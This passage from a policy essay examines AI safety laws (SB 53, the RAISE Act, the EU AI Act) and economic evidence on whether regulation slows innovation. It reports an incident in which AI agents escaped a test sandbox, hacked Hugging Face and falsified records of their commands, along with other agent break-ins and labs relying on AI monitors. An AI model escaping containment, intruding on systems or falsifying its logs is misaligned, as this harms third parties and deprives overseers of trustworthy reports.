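| METR's test of Mythos 5.1, September | The model for ten business days, plus company data and an interview | Anthropic could edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR's study of AI-accelerated research, November | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
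| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Much like an employee's for six METR staff | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator | Evaluators publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

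Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, since publishing a better way to do AI research would speed up the race, but it is also a commercial one, and readers who can't see the missing evidence can't tell which mattered more. METR did publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't discuss forecasts for future models, which are the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November 10 statement.

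Outsiders can therefore check some promises much better than others. Anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes a risk report on time, and researchers such as FAR.AI's can attack a released model to see whether its classifiers work. It is much harder to check whether a company monitors its own agents properly, or whether it would hold back a profitable model that failed a test. Embedded evaluators can look into the monitoring, but even they won't know whether the company would hold back such a model until one fails.

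Evaluators also can't decide whether Anthropic's precautions are adequate. Under its February policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, must also approve if the company's argument is largely that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An evaluator who thought a training run was too dangerous could tell the company and then, subject to redactions, the public, but could not stop the run.

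## What AI safety laws require and how they have fared

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a government could stop a dangerous training run if a law gave it that power. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor agreed to sign the other only after legislators dropped the ban. The state laws that survived mostly require companies to publish their safety policies and report accidents.

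| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor | For a first violation that did harm, 10% of the computing cost of training; 30% after that | Vetoed in September 2024 |
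| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and reports, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above both of SB 53's thresholds | Publish a detailed framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, help pay for a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
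| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers who offer such models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

### The bill California rejected

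California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as a chemical weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and confirm before release that it had taken reasonable care. Both chambers passed the bill by about three to one.

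Opponents expected the bill to slow development. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. But the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Critics also found the "reasonable care" standard too vague, and feared that developers would need to be confident that nobody could ever use their model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters answered that the standard didn't require certainty and that existing law already held developers to it.

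The objection about open-weight models was harder to answer. If a company might be held responsible for copies it can't shut down, its safest choice is not to publish the weights. Wiener narrowed the shutdown rule in response, and the final bill treated a copy as a new model if someone spent more than $10 million retraining it. The original developer would still have had some responsibility for copies that people altered for less than that.

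Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the risks were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But Newsom said he vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by size rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, and the public might feel falsely reassured while a smaller model did the damage. This is a reasonable criticism of thresholds, but it doesn't explain why he preferred the next bill, which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations.

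The veto means that nobody ever tested the prediction that SB 1047 would slow AI down.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, a year later. It kept the disclosure rules and whistleblower protections but dropped the yearly audits and the shutdown requirement.

Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, which would ease the Collingridge dilemma of acting too early or too late. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the state checks what they say. The Reason Foundation makes a similar case from a more skeptical starting point in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It praises the law for following existing national and international standards instead of inventing new ones, and expects the reports to help legislators write better rules later.

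A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to a copy of the law's text from the law firm Sidley. This duty goes beyond what most companies published voluntarily. The requirement is sensible because the Hugging Face attack began with internal use.

Otherwise the law does little to slow the major developers. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, notes that they already published frameworks, so the law mainly requires them to keep doing so. It doesn't make anybody wait before releasing a model.

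ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, so the attorney general has to rely on news stories, tips from employees and his own suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The bill had become weaker on its way to him. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the late amendments:

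- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Some kinds of incident now counted only if they actually did harm.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Risk assessments of internal models became confidential summaries for the state instead of public documents.
- A false statement no longer broke the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

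Some of these changes are easy to defend. For example, a public report on an unreleased model's dangers might help a thief decide what to steal. The change to the definition of an incident mattered most.

### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

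The law's categories explain why. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and this attack hurt nobody. A catastrophic risk that comes true also counts, but only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category that might apply is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Some of the agents did falsify records of their commands, but this category excludes behavior during an evaluation, and the agents were taking a test at the time. One could argue that the exception wasn't meant for hacking tests, but the state didn't read it that way.

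So several hundred agents could escape from a company's sandbox and take over another company's servers without anyone having to tell the state. The office's spokesperson said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident that involves AI. That is fair, since a state agency can't investigate every leaked password. But airlines report near misses so that hazards can be fixed before anyone is hurt, and SB 53 was supposed to give the state the same sort of evidence. If an incident has to injure someone before it must be reported, the state will get that evidence too late.

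The government has not yet published how many reports it has received under the law. The first public summary is due from January 2027, and ZwillGen notes that it will be anonymous and aggregated. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

Wiener believes his first bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and he is probably right about reporting. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. A yearly audit might have found that OpenAI's sandbox leaked, or it might have taken place in March and found no problems. OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs in June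 and let the test continue, and a yearly audit doesn't correct bad decisions made during a test.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. But OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to strengthen that law by late August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

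### California sues OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He announced a lawsuit on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page, which doesn't mention SB 53. They are a ban on unfair and misleading business practices and an 1872 law that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta, the attorney general, alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it removed their safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says the company "thwarted" his investigation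 by answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited messages.

A court hasn't ruled on these allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those episodes killed or injured anyone, SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report them as losses of control.

The older laws may be more useful here. SB 53 lets a company defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and in good faith, but under the unfair competition law a statement can be misleading even if the company believed it. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each affected customer as a separate violation, and OpenAI has so many customers that the total could be large. The state is also asking for an injunction, so a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

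An order like that might slow OpenAI's research somewhat, for instance if the company had to pause hacking tests until it could prove that a sandbox was secure. It would not apply to OpenAI's rivals, although the weakness may be common. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

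### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. She signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and cut the fines by 90 percent.

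Legislators kept some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must describe their precautions "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their "approach". They have 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Its staff will do nothing else, so they are more likely to notice a missing report than California's emergency agency, which also handles wildfires.

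But New York copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not be reportable there either, so the shorter deadline will have little effect because companies will rarely have to report. The RAISE Act has no enforcement record because it doesn't take effect until January, and its office will publish its first annual report in 2028.

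Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this approach, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The similarity makes it cheaper for a company to comply in several states, since one well-written framework can meet most of their requirements, but it also means the laws have the same gaps.

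### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's law requires more. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

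A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

For the first year, the duties applied but the European Commission couldn't enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

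The act requires no approval before a general-purpose model is released, so it shouldn't delay a launch much unless the developer still has testing to finish. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released, so even the strictest of these laws might not have applied to them.

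The EU has meanwhile postponed another part of the act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, which were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed latest start dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and without them companies would have had to guess how to comply. That makes the delay easier to justify than most, but people wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm will wait longer for the act's protection.

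### Liability for defective software

A separate European directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, from December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Defects and causation are often very hard to prove with AI, because the evidence is on the developer's servers and few people could interpret it. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, or if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

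The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. A European family in the position of Adam Raine's parents could use it, though they would still have to connect the chatbot to the death. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, and so are products already on sale before the deadline.

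A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect at the time, so the directive doesn't need updating when models improve. The directive also requires no waiting period. A company that expects lawsuits may test for longer, but it decides how long is worthwhile. The incentive to test is weaker for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

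### What Washington has done

The federal government has mostly opposed state AI laws so far. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws. The department set up a task force for these cases in January. But an executive order can't override a state law. Only Congress or a court can, so SB 53 stayed in force.

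Six months later the administration moved toward safeguards with Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary 30-day testing window. Officials may have more influence in practice than the order gives them. The government reportedly had Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which would fit ARI's claim that the government already blocks releases. If that report is right, frontier models are in effect governed by an informal rule, with no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal.

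Several proposals in Congress would give federal power a basis in law or limit what states can do. Under the House's Frontier Act, licensed reviewers would judge whether developers keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. A draft called the Great American AI Act would preempt state AI laws for three years. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks that models can do would grow roughly a thousandfold in that time, though the trend may well not last that long. The risk of preempting state laws for that long would depend on the federal duties that replaced them.

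The Senate draft would do more to slow a dangerous model. Its duty of care would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing their products. A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court, which partly addresses the worry about political abuse. Stan reports that three senators were running the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They hadn't settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

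In mid-September the text was still unpublished, and the public's information came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Cruz had canceled one committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for federal rules. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

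### The lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court to halt further development of frontier models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No legislature has ordered such a halt. The groups are suing under the same unfair competition law as Bonta.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack, then describes other cases, including one in which agents got into an Australian government health database and another in which they tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity. The companies would have to explain to a judge why these public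 warnings shouldn't count against them.

Unlike the attorney general, the groups are private plaintiffs and have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, although California's supreme court has accepted that staff time an organization spends responding to a practice can count. A freeze would also go far beyond the incidents so far, which have been break-ins and false reports. Judges usually tailor an order to the violation, so a judge who was persuaded by the complaint would more likely order better sandboxes than a freeze.

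A freeze would slow the five defendants more than any statute in force. No Chinese developer is among them.

### Does law come too late?

Laws are slow. SB 53 took effect nearly two years after SB 1047 was introduced, and the RAISE Act will have taken 22 months from introduction to taking effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years after the proposal.

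California's law was already in force when Hugging Face was attacked, but it failed because legislators had narrowed the definition of an incident. The attack is therefore a poor example of law arriving too late. The state could still sue OpenAI under laws written long before language models existed. General duties, such as not misleading the public, seem to remain useful much longer than specific ones.

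These general laws can't be enforced quickly. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. That delay is tolerable when the victim can rebuild its servers. To prevent harm that can't be undone, the law has to apply before the accident, and none of the American laws in force lets a regulator step in at that point. Ziosi also warns that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, where a delay of even a few months might matter a lot.

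### Are laws weakened before they take effect?

California and New York both cut the maximum fines in their AI safety laws by 90%. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for the leading companies. New York also removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to take effect.

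The bargaining wasn't necessarily a mistake. SB 1047 reached the governor with its audits and duty of care intact, but he vetoed it, and California got no AI safety law that year. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, which is a fair estimate of the delay the veto caused. The governor might have vetoed a stronger SB 53 too. New York's legislators also showed that a governor's rewrite isn't always final.

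The weakening of these laws also explains why they have slowed development so little. Ziosi describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. Supporters can fairly cite these advances against anyone who said that disclosure rules would cripple the industry, but not as evidence that audits, shutdown rules or a ban on risky releases would have as little effect, because legislators removed those provisions before passing the laws.

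Weak laws can grow stronger after an accident changes people's minds, as one changed OpenAI's, but the states may not have enough time for that to happen. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, the same day that California's duty to publish its first figures begins. If Congress preempts the state laws early in 2027, there will be little evidence yet of whether they work.

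## Economic studies of whether regulation slows innovation

The American AI safety laws are too weak to show how much strict rules would slow development, but economists have studied strict rules in other industries for decades. To measure a rule's effect, they have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by comparing companies subject to the rule with similar companies that aren't. Most disputes over these studies are about whether that comparison was fair.

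### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It lets people see and delete the data a company holds about them, and it limits what the company may do with that data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

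The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of the market, so few users missed them, and the apps that were never launched probably mattered more. Developers can't reliably tell which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of launches may also prevent nearly half of the successful apps. Launches of apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. This estimate assumes that the law removes apps at random, which would reduce successful apps as much as the rest, but they declined somewhat less.

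The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law may have affected those developers too, since it covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, or something else may have caused apps to disappear everywhere.

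Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) favor the second explanation. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove apps whose developers hadn't updated them for newer versions of Android. It had never done this on such a scale in the ten years of its app store. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, not much more than in the quarters before.

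This reply weakens the figure for lost apps much more than the figure for new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. Something else could have affected both stores, such as a market that was filling up. But the law probably discouraged some developers from launching apps, even if Google removed many of the old ones.

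### Investment in European start-ups

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) has a better comparison. It compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019 using difference-in-differences, which measures how much an outcome changed in the regulated place and subtracts the change in an unregulated one.

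Monthly deals by European ventures fell 26.1% relative to those by American ventures after the GDPR took effect, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The drop was about 31% for ventures that depended more on data and 30.3% for those less than three years old. Steeper declines in these groups are what one would expect if the law was responsible, although the differences aren't large. Some of the effects had faded after six months.

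European deals can fall relative to American ones even if Europe doesn't lose any. Suppose both places start with 100 deals a month, and a year later Europe still has 100 while the United States has 135. Europe then has 26% fewer deals than it would have had if it had kept up. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that something like this happened, with European investment roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment in other regions grew by half. The law may have kept European investment from growing, but the data would look the same if American investment had boomed for unrelated reasons.

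*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, partly deals with this problem by also comparing industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't. A general American boom would raise investment in both kinds of industry and so cancel out. The study found a 19.2% relative decline in deals that had American investors but no European ones. A boom limited to America's data industries could still distort this result, which covers only one kind of deal.

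*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the wider literature. Most studies found that the GDPR hurt companies, especially small ones. The market for outside services that handle websites' data also became more concentrated. This supports the complaint that rules protect incumbents. But the evidence on innovation was more mixed, and the law had no apparent effect on how much content websites provided.

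### French companies with 49 employees

A French company takes on many new duties when it hires its 50th employee. It must set up a works council to represent the staff and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also needs a health and safety committee and a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study how a general regulatory burden affects innovation.

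Aghion and colleagues studied 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007, all of which had 10 to 100 employees when they first appeared in the data. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with patents dipped just below 50 employees, possibly because those firms were avoiding growth. Bigger firms might differ from smaller ones for many reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Most manufacturers patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

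Aghion and colleagues then built a model of the whole economy and estimated that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, leaving the economy about 2% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been.

The dip below 50 employees is much more certain than the 5.7% estimate, which depends on the economic model. The rules also seemed to reduce only incremental patents, which slightly improve existing technology. A firm that expects to pay the cost of crossing the threshold has a reason to attempt an innovation big enough to justify that cost. The data also leave out the largest French firms, which are most like frontier AI developers.

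The study does suggest a problem with thresholds in AI laws. A company that earns $490 million a year might hesitate to grow if California's main duties start at $500 million. But the threshold is unlikely to stop a company trying to build the world's most capable model, because it can't do that and stay small.

### Can regulation encourage innovation?

In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Porter and van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental standards lead companies to innovate, and that the resulting savings can exceed the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

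Porter and van der Linde argue that even profit-seeking companies miss changes that would save them money, because managers have limited attention. In one US government program, companies that volunteered got advice on efficient lighting, and nearly 80% of the resulting projects paid for themselves within two years. The companies could have made these changes earlier but hadn't. The electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but the replacement cost less to use and improved the product's average quality.

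These are selected examples, and companies are more likely to talk about rules that saved them money. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the economists Palmer, Oates and Portney replied that Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, while the estimated savings were less than $2 billion. Savings from innovation are harder to count than spending on pollution controls, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the savings to match the spending.

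Later research mostly supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which rules lead companies to innovate but don't leave them better off:

- *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation.
- Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, also found more innovation in clean technology, but not enough to outweigh the costs. They found short-run losses in jobs and productivity too, which were small compared with general trends.
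- Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. Positive effects were more common for whole regions and countries than for single firms.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove there is no effect, since the effect may be too small for the study to detect. But if environmental rules regularly crippled industries, the damage would probably show up in 2,000 estimates.

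Anthropic's classifiers fit the weaker version. The company made them much cheaper to run after committing to strong safeguards, but they still cost money. The stronger version would require a safeguard that saves or earns at least as much as it costs, as safety training may do when it also makes a model more reliable.

### New drugs after 1962

The closest precedent for pre-release approval of AI models is the approval of medicines. From 1938, American manufacturers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. In 1962, Congress also required them to prove that the drug worked and gave the FDA supervision of their human trials.

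Congress acted after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the American market, but the manufacturer could still give it to doctors as an experiment, as Seidman (1977) describes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. About 20,000 American patients took it, and women who had received it from American sources gave birth to ten babies with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

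In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the 1962 law. He counted new drugs per year and separated new chemical entities, whose active substance nobody had sold before, from new combinations of existing substances.

| New drugs per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| New combinations | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

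Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the 1962 law and used it to estimate how many new chemical entities would have been introduced afterward without it, since he had no country without the law for comparison. The model predicted 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article critical of the agency. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16, about 60% lower.

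The fall is too sudden to be a coincidence, but the law may not explain all of it. The second kind of drug was already declining before 1962. The thalidomide scandal could also have made manufacturers and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing.

A drop in new drugs is also less of a loss if many of the missing ones wouldn't have worked. Peltzman tested for this by looking at how demand for new drugs changed over time. If false advertising had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, they should have found out and stopped, so demand for a typical new drug should have fallen within a few years. It barely fell, and he concluded that there had been little waste. He estimated that the law brought consumers about $100 million a year in benefits and $350 to $450 million in costs, for a net loss of $250 to $350 million.

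Peltzman's test works only if doctors can tell which drugs are useless. Seidman notes that doctors generally can't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, because many patients get better anyway and others don't get better on a good drug. Steady demand might therefore mean only that doctors kept believing the advertisements. If they did, the law's benefit was larger than Peltzman estimated.

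He also tried to compare the cost of an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying important drugs. Seidman calls this part "highly speculative" because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented. Any estimate of what AI safeguards are worth has the same problem.

The pharmacologist William Wardell found that the United States had fallen considerably behind Britain in introducing new drugs between 1962 and 1971. That is better evidence than a model's prediction that the law caused delays. But as Seidman points out, whether the lag is good or bad depends on what the missing drugs are worth.

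More recent evidence suggests that the harm from requiring approval depends on how the agency carries it out. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that lowering barriers for generic drugs (copies of existing ones) after 2017 increased competition and reduced prices, and that these benefits outweighed some loss of innovation. It also found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". An agency can therefore reduce delay while still requiring approval.

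### The comparison with aviation

People who want pre-release approval for AI often prefer to compare AI with aviation. Under strict certification, air travel has grown enormously and become much safer. This is good evidence that an industry can thrive when it needs permission to sell its products.

Aviation's history doesn't clearly show what certification costs or achieves. Engines, radar, pilot training and accident investigation all improved over the decades in which flying became safer, so certification can't explain all of the improvement. The growth of air travel also doesn't show how many aircraft designs manufacturers abandoned because approval was too expensive. An economist would want to compare similar countries with and without certification, but practically every country that builds airliners requires it.

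A long review also matters more for an AI model than for an aircraft, because the model is replaced sooner. Suppose a manufacturer sells an aircraft design for 30 years after a five-year review, so that the review takes a sixth as long as the design is on sale. If an AI company replaces its best model every six months, a review in the same proportion would last one month, which is the length of the federal government's voluntary testing window. A five-year review would mean releasing a model that was ten generations out of date.

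### What compliance would cost an AI company

Suppose an AI law requires testing, reports and a yearly audit. To comply, a company needs 20 people at $400,000 each and an outside auditor at $2 million, for a total of $10 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show how much company size matters.

| | Size | $10 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer's yearly revenue | $50 billion | 0.02% |
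| One large training run | $1 billion | 1% |
| Yearly revenue at California's threshold | $500 million | 2% |
| Small firm's yearly revenue | $5 million | 200% |

The small firm couldn't survive this law, which is a good reason to exempt it. Even a much lighter rule costing $100,000 a year would use up 2% of its revenue, the same share as the $10 million for a company at the threshold.

For the frontier developer, a delayed release costs much more than compliance. Suppose a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, or $5 billion a year. If a review delays the release by 30 days, the company loses about $411 million in sales, 41 times what it spends on staff and auditors. The loss would be smaller if the model would have taken most of those sales from rivals whose releases are also delayed. An estimate that covers only staff and auditors is therefore of little use for judging the cost of a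 rule that delays releases. A rule that causes no delay is probably cheap for the biggest developers, and California's law costs them even less because they were already doing most of what it requires.

### Why apps and drugs may be poor guides to frontier AI

The GDPR studies are mostly about small companies that depend on personal data. The law made it harder for them to earn money from advertising and added legal costs that many couldn't afford. A safety rule for frontier models applies to a handful of companies that can easily afford lawyers, and it doesn't usually stop them from selling their main product. The studies are a better guide to Europe's postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, because those will also apply to small firms that make, for example, software for screening job applicants.

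The small number of frontier developers also makes them hard to study. If one of five companies releases a model late, the reason could be a safety law, a shortage of chips or a failed training run. Aghion and colleagues could average out chance events unrelated to regulation over 182,347 firms, which isn't possible with five. A rule could also have a larger effect than the earlier studies suggest. Losing a third of all apps removed 3.3% of the market, but if one of five frontier developers shut down, a large part of frontier research might stop.

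Drugs are a closer match to AI because a few large companies make many of them and because approval causes delays. But drug trials take years partly because a drug's effects on people can take that long to appear, whereas testers can run thousands of attacks on an AI model in a week. A pill also stays the same after approval, while a developer keeps changing its model and customers keep finding new uses for it. Approving AI models could therefore be faster than approving drugs, but the public would learn less from it about what happens afterward.

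Researchers who study the AI Act will have trouble finding an unaffected comparison group, as they did with the GDPR. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and developers usually sell the same model worldwide, so it affects American companies too. Comparing investment in the EU and the US would also be misleading if American AI spending grew quickly for reasons unrelated to the Act.

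Launch dates are easier to compare. If a model launches in the United States in March and in Europe in June, the delay is three months. A researcher would still need to find out whether the AI Act caused it, since the company might have been worried about privacy or competition law instead. If the act did cause it, it would still have delayed the launch rather than slowed development.

### Lost products and avoided harms

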